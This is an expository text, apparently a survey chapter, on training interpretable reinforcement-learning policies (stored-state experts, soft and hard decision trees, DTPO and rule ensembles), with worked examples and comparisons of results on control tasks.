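To keep the policy readable, Akrour and colleagues ruled out also adjusting the stored states by gradient ascent, which would be the simplest way to choose them. In their example, a self-driving car receives camera images. If gradient ascent altered the stored images, people would soon be unable to recognise anything in them, whereas a recorded image shows a real situation in which the car brakes or turns. The same problem arises with a robot whose state consists of 28 numbers, because most combinations of those numbers do not describe a posture it can take.

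The procedure therefore has to pick K states from the record. There are about 10^28 ways to choose 10 of the 3,008 states in one batch, too many to try. The KL limit also rules out submodular optimisation, a standard family of methods for this kind of problem, so the procedure uses random search.

The search needs a score for each candidate set of states. In the 2019 workshop version, Akrour and colleagues chose states by their advantages throughout and removed the experts with the least influence every five rounds, but the list of states settled too early. For the journal version, they got better results by choosing states that cover the region the program visits and using the advantages mainly to adjust the actions and weights.

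Their first measure of coverage was how rarely the policy falls back on the default action. This led to several stored states crowded together in places that the program often visited. The measure they adopted rewards a set of stored states when each visited state is close to exactly one of them. If φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on are the closeness values exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²), sorted from highest to lowest, the score is

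$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\Big[\varphi_1(s) - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi_i(s)\Big],$$

and N = 3 gave the best results.

The small example, where N = 2 because there are only two experts, shows how the two measures differ. Suppose the search tries moving the second stored state from 2 to 0.1, right next to the first. At state 0.5, the default's share falls from 0.22 to 0.13, so the crowded pair is better by the first measure. The score under the adopted measure falls from 0.34 to 0.04, so the search rejects the change.

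In each search round, the procedure randomly picks some experts to replace and draws the same number of recorded states as substitutes. It is more likely to pick experts with little influence, because replacing them is less likely to break the KL limit, and more likely to draw substitutes far from the states already stored. In both draws, a candidate's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so the first is twice as likely to be drawn as the second. Each substitute takes over the action of the expert it replaces. After many such draws, the procedure discards every set that breaks the KL limit and keeps the remaining set with the highest score. The first search tries to replace all K experts at once. If no draw improves the score, the procedure halves the number and tries again.

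A clean-up step then sets weights to zero, starting with the smallest, for as long as the policy stays within the KL limit. It replaces each example whose weight it set to zero with a recorded state-action pair that has a high advantage, again with a weight of zero.

The swaps thus don't use the critic. They depend only on which states the program visits, and an average over those states gives little weight to rare ones. A rare situation that calls for an unusual action could therefore end up without its own stored state. The clean-up step partly offsets this because it uses the advantages.

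### Why standard trust-region updates fail

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is the best-known algorithm with a KL constraint. It replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation around q, the policy that collected the data. This works when the search for a better policy starts from q, where the divergence is zero.

After a swap, the gradient steps no longer start from q. Suppose the random search replaces the stored state 2 with 1.9 and changes nothing else. The mean action at state 0.5 drops from 0.59 to 0.55, and the divergence is already 0.005, a third of the limit, before any gradient step. TRPO's approximation would still treat the divergence as zero at this point and could allow too large an update.

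A swap also interferes with Akrour and colleagues' own method of shortening a step, which finds a mixture of the old and new influences, wᵢ(s), and converts it back into weights. The conversion is trivial when the stored states stay the same, because each influence is a weight multiplied by the same closeness value as before. But when a stored state changes, so do the closeness values, and in general no single set of weights reproduces the mixture in every state. After a swap or a deletion, the procedure therefore updates only the actions and the noise and leaves the weights until the next round, which is why the rounds alternate. If the search finds no improvement, the procedure does a full update immediately.

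Akrour and colleagues concede that an update this complicated "might not be desirable". It also takes a lot of computation. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the project, Tateo calls a computing cluster crucial, partly because of the random search, and concludes that readable policies often require a more complicated algorithm and more computing time.

### Performance on seven tasks

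Akrour and colleagues ran their main experiments on seven simulated control tasks, with 25 runs for each setting. In four of the tasks, a robot in the PyBullet physics simulator learns to move forward. They tried policies with 10, 20 and 40 experts on these four tasks, and with 5, 10 and 20 on the three easier ones. They compared these policies with neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by PPO and by TRPO, and with a linear policy trained by TRPO.

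| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | Walks consistently with 10 experts; well ahead of both neural policies with 40 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Competitive with the neural policies with 20 experts |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs, running) | Walks with 10 experts; slightly ahead of PPO and close to TRPO with 40 |
| Walker2D (two legs, upright) | Only keeps its balance, even with 40 experts |
| Bipedal Walker, Pendulum, Inverted Pendulum | Better than the linear policy with 5 experts; close to the neural policies with 20 |

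With the largest number of experts on each task, the method had a higher return than PPO on five of the seven tasks and than TRPO on two. With the small numbers of experts that are easiest to read, both neural policies did better on all seven. Akrour and colleagues say in the abstract that the method matches neural policies, which is fair for 20 or 40 experts but not for 5 or 10. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that readability reduces performance somewhat. Vincze and colleagues also describe readable policies as generally weaker than opaque ones.

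The readable policies are also small. On the Ant task, each expert takes 37 numbers: 28 for the stored state, eight for the action and one for the weight. The noise takes eight more, so a policy with ten experts has 378 numbers and one with 40 has 1,488. The neural policy has 6,544. The linear policy has 232, but each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all 28 measurements, which is hard to interpret.

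The failure on Walker2D has no clear explanation. Akrour and colleagues doubt that the number of state variables caused it, since the Ant has more state variables and learned to walk with ten experts.

These results show that stored states make a better readable policy than a linear controller on these tasks. The experiments didn't include decision trees or rule lists, so they don't show how stored states compare with those methods.

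In the 2019 workshop version, which used 11 runs for each setting, Akrour and colleagues reported that policies with five experts always learned to walk on Bipedal Walker, though not very well. On a hopping task, most five-expert policies only kept their balance, but a few learned to hop.

### Reading the learned gaits

A stored state of 28 numbers is hard to interpret by reading it, so Akrour and colleagues animated each expert by placing the simulated robot in the stored state and repeating the stored action for five time steps. They also plotted each expert's influence over an episode to see which experts were active and when.

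The Hopper's policy is the easiest to follow. One expert pushes the robot off the ground in a short burst. A second rotates the ankle right afterwards, which brings the foot parallel to the floor. A third handles the landing and is active the longest, because the robot spends most of its time in the air. The cycle then repeats.

The Half-Cheetah uses four experts. The left leg pushes off before the right, and the right leg extends slightly before the left for the landing.

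In the earlier version of the paper, Akrour and colleagues took the best of the 25 Ant runs with ten experts and ran its policy without noise. Experts 4 and 6 had clear, high peaks of influence. They then looked for experts that were active when those two were not, and added experts 5 and 2. In the animations, the Ant walks by moving two opposite legs at a time. Experts 5 and 6 each rotate one pair of legs, expert 4 turns the body anticlockwise, and expert 2 pulls back a previously extended leg.

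This account is more specific than anyone could get from the 6,544 numbers of a neural policy, but it is limited as evidence of readability. Akrour and colleagues interpreted their own policies and did not test whether other people would read them the same way. For the Ant, they analysed the best run, which may be more orderly than a typical one. Their method of inspection also needs a simulator that can place the robot in any chosen state, and placing a physical robot this way may be impossible. The animations show each action on its own, whereas the running policy blends several of them with the default.

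### Three experts in use, ten in training

Fewer than half of the experts in a trained policy have much influence. The Hopper's gait relies on three out of ten and the Half-Cheetah's on four. Training with only three or four experts from the start would give an even shorter policy, but when Akrour and colleagues tried this, the policies did not learn to walk and at best kept the robot from falling. So a short policy that moves the robot may well exist, but training does not find it directly, which is an instance of the optimisation gap.

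The other experts may also do something that plots of a steady gait don't show. The Ant starts each episode by falling from a height, and its regular gait begins only at about step 70. One of its ten experts, number 9, is active only in the first few steps. The robot may need an expert like this to land in a position from which it can start walking, even though the expert looks redundant in plots of the gait.

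Akrour and colleagues removed the redundant experts by hand for their analysis. They regard this as a stopgap and expect that a better algorithm could find the smaller policies. For now, anyone given a policy with ten experts has to work out which ones matter, and someone checking it for safety should probably look at the rarely used ones too.

### What happens when gradients move the stored states

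Requiring stored states to come from the record makes training much more complicated. Akrour and colleagues tested whether the requirement is worth the added complexity on the four PyBullet walking tasks. They kept the same form of policy but let PPO and TRPO adjust the stored states by gradient, along with everything else, in 24 runs for each setting.

Neither algorithm in its standard form learned a successful gait in any run on any task, even on the Half-Cheetah, where PPO had a higher average return than the method with recorded states. A high return therefore does not prove that the robot walks properly.

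Akrour and colleagues then added the entropy constraint from their own method, which keeps the program exploring for longer. With this constraint, the return on most tasks stayed low while the algorithm searched for a useful set of states, and then rose. On every task, at least one of the two algorithms ended with a higher return than the method with recorded states, but both did so on only one. This is to be expected, because smooth adjustment is an easier problem than random search and can reach more policies.

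The policies were much harder to read. In several stored states of a Half-Cheetah policy, parts of the robot's body passed through each other or the robot had an unnatural orientation. When Akrour and colleagues animated the experts, the movements had so little to do with the robot's actual gait that the researchers could not break the gait down into parts.

This can happen because, in the formula for the influence, a stored state affects the policy only through its distance from the states the program visits, so nothing in the objective favours realistic stored states. Suppose the state in the small example can never be below 0. A stored state of −1 with a weight of about 30 has the same influence at state 0.5 as a stored state of 0 with a weight of 4. Gradient ascent can produce either, although a state of −1 can never occur.

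Both sets of policies have the same form and the same number of experts, so they are equally readable by those criteria. Any difference in readability depends only on whether the stored states mean something to a person. To make the states meaningful, Akrour and colleagues accept a more complicated algorithm and, in many cases, a lower return.

### The choice of distance

Understanding the policy's rules depends on understanding what "close" means. Akrour and colleagues use the Euclidean distance, which is computed from the squared differences in all state variables, weighted equally. A difference of 1 in a joint angle therefore counts as much as a difference of 1 in a velocity, even if one matters more for the task.

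The temperature τ also needs tuning. Two states that differ by 0.5 in each of 28 variables have a squared distance of 7. Their closeness is about 0.001 with τ = 1 and about 0.1 with τ = 0.33. Akrour and colleagues used 0.33 for the Ant and the Half-Cheetah and 1 for the other tasks.

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity between images, because two photographs of the same road taken a moment apart can differ in nearly every pixel. Akrour and colleagues suggest learning the distance instead, constrained so that states which tend to follow one another count as close. They also suggest converting the state into a description with meaningful parts and using a simple distance on that. Either way, people would have to understand the learned distance, or the policy would again contain an opaque component. The method still cannot solve the Rubik's cube. To do so with a short list of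 examples, the program would need a more abstract notion of when two positions are alike.

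## How are decision trees trained against a neural critic?

A decision tree, like a set of stored states, combines numbers that training can adjust smoothly with choices that it can't. For example, a cart-pole tree with a single split might push right with probability 0.9 if the pole's angle is above 2°, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The policy gradient can adjust the two probabilities in the leaves, but not the threshold. If the recorded states have angles of 1°, 3° and 5°, moving the threshold from 2° to 2.5° leaves the probabilities in all three states unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Moving it past 3° changes one of them from 0.9 to 0.1. The choice of which measurement to split on has no derivative at all, because it can't be varied continuously.

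Some earlier methods avoided the problem by restricting what training could change. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) describes one method in which experts fix the splits and gradient descent adjusts only the leaves, and others that add splits one at a time but can never revise them. Later methods train the whole tree by smoothing the splits, by keeping them hard and substituting an artificial gradient, or by refitting the tree from scratch after every batch of data.

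### Soft trees

Silva and colleagues replaced each yes-or-no split with a smooth gate, which Suárez and Lutsko had proposed in 1999 for ordinary prediction tasks. The gate is

$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot s - \varphi)}}.$$

The vector β gives each measurement a weight, φ is the threshold, and α sets how steep the gate is. A tree with one gate and two leaves then has the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \mu(s)\,p_a^{\text{true}} + \big(1-\mu(s)\big)\,p_a^{\text{false}},$$

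where the two values of p are the leaves' probabilities for action a. In a larger tree, the share of each leaf is the product of the gate values on the way to it. The threshold now has a useful derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial \varphi} = -\alpha\,\mu(s)\big(1-\mu(s)\big)\big(p_a^{\text{true}} - p_a^{\text{false}}\big).$$

In the small example, with α = 1 and a weight of 1 on the angle, a state with an angle of 3° has a gate value of 0.73. The probability of pushing right is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68, and its derivative with respect to the threshold is about −0.16. If pushing right was better than average in this state, according to the critic's estimates, the update lowers the threshold.

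Very steep gates would make the soft tree nearly equivalent to a hard one, but they would also bring back the original problem. With α = 10, the derivative in the same state shrinks to about −0.0004. A soft tree therefore trains well only while its gates are gentle, and it has to be converted into a hard tree afterwards.

Silva and colleagues harden the tree by keeping only the measurement with the largest weight at each node, dividing the threshold by that weight, and replacing the gate with a yes-or-no test. Each leaf then always takes its most probable action. They applied the same procedure to rule lists.

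A single node shows what can go wrong. Marton and colleagues print a soft tree for cart-pole whose first gate is the logistic function of

$$-1.14 \times \text{position} - 0.30 \times \text{velocity} + 0.94 \times \text{angle} + 0.11 \times \text{angular velocity} + 0.99.$$

During an episode, the position ranges from −2.4 to 2.4, while the angle, in radians, stays between about −0.21 and 0.21. The gate therefore responds far more to the position than to the angle. But the angle has the largest positive weight, so the hardening rule keeps the angle and drops the rest. The new test is whether the angle is above −0.99/0.94, or about −60°. This is true in every state because the episode ends at 12°, so the hardened node always takes the same branch. Picking the weight with the largest absolute value would give "position below 0.87", which is closer to the soft gate but still doesn't depend on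 the pole.

### Policy gradient or Q-learning for a soft tree

The leaves of a soft tree can hold either action probabilities or Q-values. Silva and colleagues first asked which version gradient descent could train more reliably. They analysed a chain of four states, where the episode ends in states 1 and 4, and states 2 and 3 each give a reward of 1. The best policy is to move right from state 2 and left from state 3, so the ideal threshold is 2.5. They set the leaves to suitable values, varied only the threshold, and looked for points where the total update is zero, since training can get stuck there.

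Q-learning had five stopping points, only one of them at 2.5. The policy gradient had one, at about 2.465 when the episode starts in state 2 and 2.535 when it starts in state 3, which averages to 2.5. This agrees with Anderson's experiment, where fitting values more closely moved the boundary between actions to the wrong place. These results are a good reason to prefer policy gradients, but the analysis covers only one tiny task and one parameter, and a larger tree could have poor stopping points under either method.

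### What hardening loses

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees and soft rule lists with PPO on four tasks: cart-pole, landing a small spacecraft (lunar lander), following two spreading wildfires with two drones, and a short battle in the video game StarCraft. PPO uses a critic, but they do not specify whether theirs was a neural network or another tree. They tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves and lists with 1 to 32 rules, ran five seeds on cart-pole and lunar lander, and reported the best configuration on each task. The distilled tree in the last column copies the actions of the best trained model.

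| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Soft rule list | Hardened rule list | Neural policy | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

The soft trees did at least as well as the neural policies on all four tasks. Hardening barely reduced the return on cart-pole and reduced it only a little on wildfire tracking, but on lunar lander the return went from positive to clearly negative. The StarCraft rule list lost nearly all of its return. In the hardened list for lunar lander, earlier rules make many later ones unreachable.

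The comparison with neural policies is weaker than it looks, because the network that the soft tree matched on lunar lander was a weak one. On cart-pole and lunar lander, the best network that Silva and colleagues found had no hidden layers, so it was a linear policy. Its return on lunar lander was 87.7, far below the 241 that Marton and colleagues later got from a network with three hidden layers.

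Marton and colleagues also trained soft trees and then hardened them, using a modified version of the same procedure. Their return on cart-pole dropped much more, from 500 to 128. On the pendulum task, where the program swings up a rod and holds it upright, the return fell from −310 to −1,343. Their soft trees for these two tasks were seven levels deep, and one badly hardened node near the top can send states down the wrong branch, which may explain part of the difference. Neither group tuned the soft trees for their return after hardening, so better results may be possible. Still, a soft tree's high return during training is clearly a poor guide to how well the hardened tree that people will read performs.

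### Hard trees with an artificial gradient

SYMPOL, the system of Marton and colleagues, doesn't need a hardening step because the tree is hard throughout training. It uses a way of training trees by gradient descent called GradTree, which stores more numbers than the finished tree needs. Each node has a weight wᵢ and a threshold τᵢ for every measurement sᵢ, and uses only the measurement j with the largest weight. The split is

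$$S(s) = \operatorname{round}\!\big(\sigma(s_j - \tau_j)\big), \qquad j = \arg\max_i w_i,$$

where σ is the logistic function. The rounded value is 1 when the measurement is above its threshold and 0 when it is below, so every state follows exactly one path.

The true derivative of this function is still zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL replaces it with a straight-through gradient: the program computes the output with the hard operations, but when it calculates the gradient, it behaves as if the rounding and the choice of the largest weight had passed their inputs through unchanged. With z = sⱼ − τⱼ, this gives

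$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \tau_j} \approx -\sigma'(z), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial w_i} \approx \sigma'(z)\,(s_i - \tau_i).$$

In the small cart-pole example, an angle of 3° is above the 2° threshold, so the hard tree pushes right with probability 0.9, compared with 0.68 for the soft tree. The artificial derivative of that probability with respect to the threshold is −0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1), or −0.16, the same as for the soft tree. The update therefore moves the threshold as it would in a soft tree, but the recorded actions and rewards come from the hard tree.

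The second formula also applies to measurements that the node isn't using. If the angular velocity is 0.5 above its stored threshold, its weight receives a gradient half as large as the angle's. Over many states, another measurement's weight can become the largest, and the node then switches to that measurement.

Following a straight-through gradient is not guaranteed to improve the hard tree, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) reports results on ordinary classification data. On a set of complex datasets, single trees trained this way scored 0.725 on average, slightly below the 0.749 of trees from CART, a standard algorithm that picks one split at a time. But in reinforcement learning, the method has the advantage that it can keep adjusting an existing tree as the data change, inside an unmodified algorithm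 such as PPO.

For discrete actions, each leaf holds a probability for every action. For continuous actions, each leaf holds the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, and the policy learns the spread separately.

### Keeping the training stable

If an update changes the split at the top of a tree, states can land in different leaves. The policy then visits other states, so the next batch of data may differ greatly from the last. Marton and colleagues made three changes to the training procedure to reduce this instability.

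- The number of moves collected before each update grows in stages, doubling until it is 128 times the starting value. Small early batches allow frequent updates while the policy is poor, and large later batches make the estimates less noisy.
- The batch size for each gradient step grows at the same rate.
- Weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters toward zero, applies to the feature weights and the leaves but not to the thresholds. It keeps a node's current measurement from getting so far ahead that no other can overtake it.

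They then removed each change in turn and measured the average return over five control tasks, scaled so that 1 is the best result and values near 0 are poor. The complete method scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.87 without weight decay, 0.60 without the growing number of moves, and 0.37 without the growing batch size.

A fourth test replaced the neural critic with a tree of the same architecture as the policy, and it produced the largest drop, to 0.08. The return fell from 500 to 136 on cart-pole and from −57 to −277 on lunar lander. This is the most direct evidence that a readable policy benefits from a neural critic. However, the tree critic had to use the policy's training settings, and settings chosen for the critic might have recovered some of the loss.

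Another result in the same paper suggests that the neural critic's advantage depends on the task. For the soft-tree policies, Marton and colleagues used an automatic search to choose between a neural critic and a soft-tree critic. The search selected the neural critic on all five control tasks but the soft-tree critic on four of five grid-world tasks, where the state describes which objects are on nearby squares. A tree may represent values well enough in such simple worlds.

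### SYMPOL's returns

The experiments on the control tasks used five training runs of a million steps each, with five test episodes per run. The tasks were cart-pole, lunar lander, pendulum, Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm above a line) and mountain car (driving an underpowered car out of a valley). Two of the columns are for distilled trees, one limited to five levels of tests and the other to eight.

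| Task | SYMPOL | Neural policy | Hardened soft tree | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −72 | −205 | −97 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | 241 | −221 | −197 | −150 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 95 | −10 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 | −1,343 | −1,251 | −854 |

SYMPOL clearly outperformed the other trees on cart-pole, lunar lander and pendulum, but distilled trees did about as well on Acrobot and mountain car. Marton and colleagues describe SYMPOL as free of "information loss", meaning that the tree people read is the one that training optimised. This is true by construction, but the tree can still perform worse than a network. On lunar lander, SYMPOL's return was almost 300 below that of the neural policy.

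On the grid-world tasks, SYMPOL came much closer to the network's performance. In a room where the program has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 against the network's 0.760. A tree is better suited to tests such as "is there lava ahead?" than to physical quantities, which often matter in combination.

SYMPOL allows seven levels of tests, which gives at most 255 nodes including the leaves. Removing redundant branches left an average of 50.5 nodes on the control tasks, ranging from 23 on mountain car to 79 on Acrobot. The distilled trees of depth 8 averaged 292 nodes. A tree of 50 nodes is still hard to take in at once. In a 59-node tree for cart-pole, the upper levels mostly test the pole's angle and angular velocity, while many lower splits test the cart's position, which is not needed for a perfect score.

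Training took 29 seconds per million steps on average, compared with 24 for a neural policy. The method also worked with A2C, a simpler and less stable actor-critic algorithm, though the pendulum return fell to −502. Marton's thesis gives the same PPO returns and tree sizes for the control tasks.

### A learned tree, step by step

One of the trees that Marton and colleagues print in full is small enough to follow here. The program moves through a room on a grid and has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees only the squares immediately around and ahead of it. Training placed the goal and the lava at random. The tree has seven tests and eight leaves:

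- If the goal is directly to the left, turn left.
- Otherwise, if the goal is directly to the right, turn right.
- Otherwise, check whether there is a wall two squares ahead.
  - If there is a wall and the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, turn left if there is lava to the right, and move forward if not.
  - If there is a wall but the goal is not in that position, move forward if the goal is directly ahead, and turn left if not.
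  - If there is no wall, turn right if there is lava directly ahead, and move forward if not.

Suppose the square ahead is empty with a wall beyond it, the square to the right is ordinary floor, and the goal is diagonally ahead to the right. The first two tests fail because the goal is not directly to either side. The tests for a wall and for a goal on the diagonal both succeed. There is no lava to the right, so the program moves forward.

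The goal is now directly to the right, and the second test makes the program turn right. With the goal directly ahead, the program moves forward whether or not there is a wall behind it, and the episode ends successfully.

The trace also shows that the tree reaches the first move without checking whether the square directly ahead contains lava. In a layout with lava there, the program would step into it.

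### Refitting the tree after every batch

Vos and Verwer's Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO) uses the critic's advantages to compute improved action probabilities for the recorded states. It then fits a new tree to these probabilities by ordinary regression, so it never calculates a gradient for a split.

Training starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. Each round then goes through these steps:

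1. The program runs the current tree for 10,000 moves and records the states, actions and rewards.
2. The critic, a neural network with two layers of 64 units, supplies the advantage estimates, and the procedure rescales them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. For each recorded state, the procedure takes the logarithms l of the current action probabilities, moves them a step of size η along the gradient of the objective L, and converts the result back into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them add up to 1:

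$$Y = \operatorname{softmax}\big(l + \eta\,\nabla L(l)\big).$$

4. A standard regression-tree algorithm fits a new tree to the states and their targets Y. It picks one split at a time, choosing the measurement and threshold that most reduce the squared error.
5. The new tree replaces the old one if it improves the objective. The procedure then updates the critic.

Training uses the policy-gradient objective without PPO's limit on the size of each policy change. For a recorded move with action a, the gradient component for action k is Â(1 − π(a|s)) if k = a, and −Âπ(k|s) otherwise.

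Suppose that in the first round, with both probabilities at 0.5, the program pushed right in four states. The rescaled advantage was −1 at angles of −3° and −1°, and +1 at 1° and 3°. With η = 1, the target probability for pushing right is 0.27 in the first two states and 0.73 in the other two. The regression algorithm splits at 0°, which fits these targets exactly. If the next batch has the same pattern, the targets on the right-hand side rise from 0.73 to 0.82, and those on the left fall by the same amount. The thresholds can move freely between rounds because each fit recomputes them.

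Every ten rounds, the procedure tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. After 1,500 rounds, it outputs the copy with the highest return. Making the leaves deterministic is a mild form of hardening, since the splits are already hard.

Refitting makes the method simple but needs a lot of data. Unlike a neural network, which keeps what it learned from earlier batches in its weights, a DTPO tree keeps only what the current batch can reproduce, so its behaviour in states missing from that batch can change arbitrarily. Vos and Verwer found 10,000 moves per batch enough for most tasks and suggest 50,000 for harder ones. They search over policies instead of learning Q-values because a small tree has few leaves, and a policy gradient uses them on states that the policy reaches.

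### DTPO against VIPER

Vos and Verwer tested DTPO on 17 tasks with three seeds each and limited the trees to 16 leaves. They compared it with VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a neural network that has learned Q-values, in this case a deep Q-network (DQN). In the table, PPO refers to a neural policy.

| Task | DTPO | VIPER | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 493.8 | 367.1 | 305.6 | 492.6 |
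| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 413.6 | 444.0 | 599.1 | 517.1 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −628.5 | −207.5 | −153.8 | −149.3 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 squares | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Three-dimensional navigation | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger and antelope | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

VIPER had the higher average return on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on seven, though some margins are too small to settle with three seeds. The large differences mostly reflect how well the neural networks performed. In the navigation and tiger tasks, the DQN that VIPER copied had learned almost nothing useful, while DTPO came close to PPO. PPO had a higher return than DTPO on 11 tasks, a lower one on five, and the same on one.

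DTPO's pendulum result shows a failure of training. Both tree methods were limited to 16 leaves, so VIPER's return of −207.5 shows that trees of this size can perform much better than the ones DTPO usually found. At least 420 points of DTPO's shortfall therefore come from the optimisation gap, not the size limit.

In a separate experiment, Vos and Verwer varied the number of leaves and kept the best of six runs at each size. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal performance on cart-pole, eight on a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares, and 16 on the pendulum. The harder version of cart-pole needed at least 64. Because these are the best runs, a single training run with the same number of leaves may do worse.

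The four-leaf tree for cart-pole first tests which way the pole is turning and then which way it leans. On all four paths, it pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans. The first test can therefore affect the action only because the two branches use slightly different angle thresholds.

### Cart-pole in all three studies

No experiment in these papers compares SYMPOL with DTPO, and the studies differ in tree size and amount of training. Vos and Verwer trained DTPO for about 15 million steps, while SYMPOL trained for one million. Cart-pole is the only task with the same rules and actions in all three studies.

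| | Silva and colleagues | Marton and colleagues | Vos and Verwer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Not specified | Neural network | Neural network |
| Readable tree | At most 32 leaves | 39 nodes on average | At most 16 leaves |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Return of the readable tree | 499.5 | 500 | 493.8 |
| Return of the neural policy | 500 | 500 | 492.6 |
| Return of distilled trees | 66.3 | 446 to 480 | 367.1 |

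The directly trained trees all score close to the maximum of 500 on cart-pole, so we can't tell from this task which method is best. The distilled trees vary far more, from 66 to 480, partly because of the quality of the networks they copy. The DQN in Vos and Verwer's experiment reached only 305.6. A large lead over a distilled tree may therefore reflect how well the researchers distilled the network as much as the advantage of training the tree directly.

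## How are rules, logic, formulas and small linear controllers trained?

As with decision trees, a neural critic can supply gradients for the numbers in these policies, such as rule weights and formula constants. Each method also needs a way to choose the discrete parts, such as rule conditions and formula operators.

### Rules with weights

In a rule list, the first matching rule decides the action. In an additive rule ensemble, every matching rule contributes. Each rule has a condition and a weight, and the output is the sum

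$$f(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\, q_i(s),$$

where qᵢ(s) is 1 if the state meets the condition of rule i and 0 if it doesn't. A condition can join several threshold tests with "and". To use an ensemble as a policy, the designer gives each action its own sum and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function.

For example, suppose the score for pushing left in cart-pole is always 0, and the score for pushing right has three invented rules:

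- add 1.5 if the angle is above 0°;
- add 1.0 if the angular velocity is above 0.5;
- subtract 0.8 if the cart is more than 2 units right of the centre.

If all three conditions hold, the score is 1.7, and the policy pushes right with probability 0.85. A reader can consider each one separately but has to add up all the matching rules to find the action.

*Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs an actor of this kind with a neural critic and trains them with advantage actor-critic (A2C). The rules' conditions are the difficult part to learn. Much of the relevant technique comes from ordinary prediction, where researchers build rule ensembles by boosting, which adds one rule at a time.

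### How boosting adds a rule

Standard gradient boosting calculates, for each data point, the direction in which the output should move to reduce the error. It then picks the rule whose pattern of ones and zeros best matches those directions and gives it a weight. It doesn't change the weights of earlier rules.

A short ensemble can fit better if the procedure refits all the weights after adding each rule. But *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2024) showed that refitting is not enough, because standard boosting chooses each new rule as if the old weights could not change. In the paper's example, three data points have targets of −10, −6 and 5. The first rule covers points 1 and 2 with a weight of −8, leaving errors of −2, 2 and 5. The next rule can cover either point 3 alone or points 2 and 3.

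| Outputs | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −10 | −6 | 5 | |
| First rule only | −8 | −8 | 0 | 11 |
| Add a rule for point 3, refit | −8 | −8 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Add a rule for points 2 and 3, refit | −10.33 | −5.67 | 4.67 | 0.11 |

Standard boosting scores a rule by |g·q| / ‖q‖, where q is the rule's list of ones and zeros and g is the gradient of the error. The rule for point 3 scores 5 and the rule for points 2 and 3 scores 7/√2, or about 4.95, so standard boosting picks the rule for point 3, which is the worse choice. The broader rule scores lower because its single weight has to compromise between the small correction at point 2 and the large one at point 3. That compromise is unnecessary when the first rule's weight can also change.

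Orthogonal gradient boosting uses the score

$$\frac{|g_\perp \cdot q|}{\lVert q_\perp\rVert + \epsilon}.$$

The symbol ⊥ marks the part of a list that the existing rules cannot reproduce with any choice of weights, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the example, removing the part of the broader rule that the first rule can reproduce leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), of length 1.22. The broader rule now scores 7/1.22 ≈ 5.7, and the narrow one still scores 5.

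The procedure searches for the best-scoring condition by starting with one that always holds and adding one threshold test at a time. It can keep only the most promising candidates at each stage, or use upper bounds on the score to rule out whole groups of conditions without missing the best one.

The new score favours rules that cover more cases, and these tend to have fewer tests. Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues measured an ensemble's complexity as the number of rules plus the total number of tests. On a dataset of used-car prices, their method needed a complexity of 27 to reach an error that the best alternative reached at 46. This gives a person substantially less to read, but the experiment used fixed data, not data that change as a policy learns.

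### Replacing weak rules

Data from reinforcement learning do change, so rules that were useful early may become useless. If the ensemble could only grow, it would soon be too long to read. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, dealt with this in an earlier system that keeps the number of rules fixed. Each replacement has four steps:

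1. Remove the rule whose weight has the smallest absolute value.
2. Refit the weights of the remaining rules.
3. Add the rule with the highest orthogonal boosting score.
4. Refit all the weights again.

The procedure repeats these steps until the error stops falling, up to a maximum number of repetitions. In the three-point example, replacement can correct standard boosting's mistake. It removes the rule for point 3, whose weight of 5 is smaller in magnitude than the other rule's 8, and adds the broader rule. The error drops from 2.67 to 0.11.

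The 2025 paper also cites a guarantee that replacement comes close to the error of a shorter reference ensemble. As stated there, the guarantee requires about 1 + 16/λ² times as many rules as the reference, where λ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. If λ is 1, that is 17 times, so the guarantee is of little use for an ensemble of ten rules.

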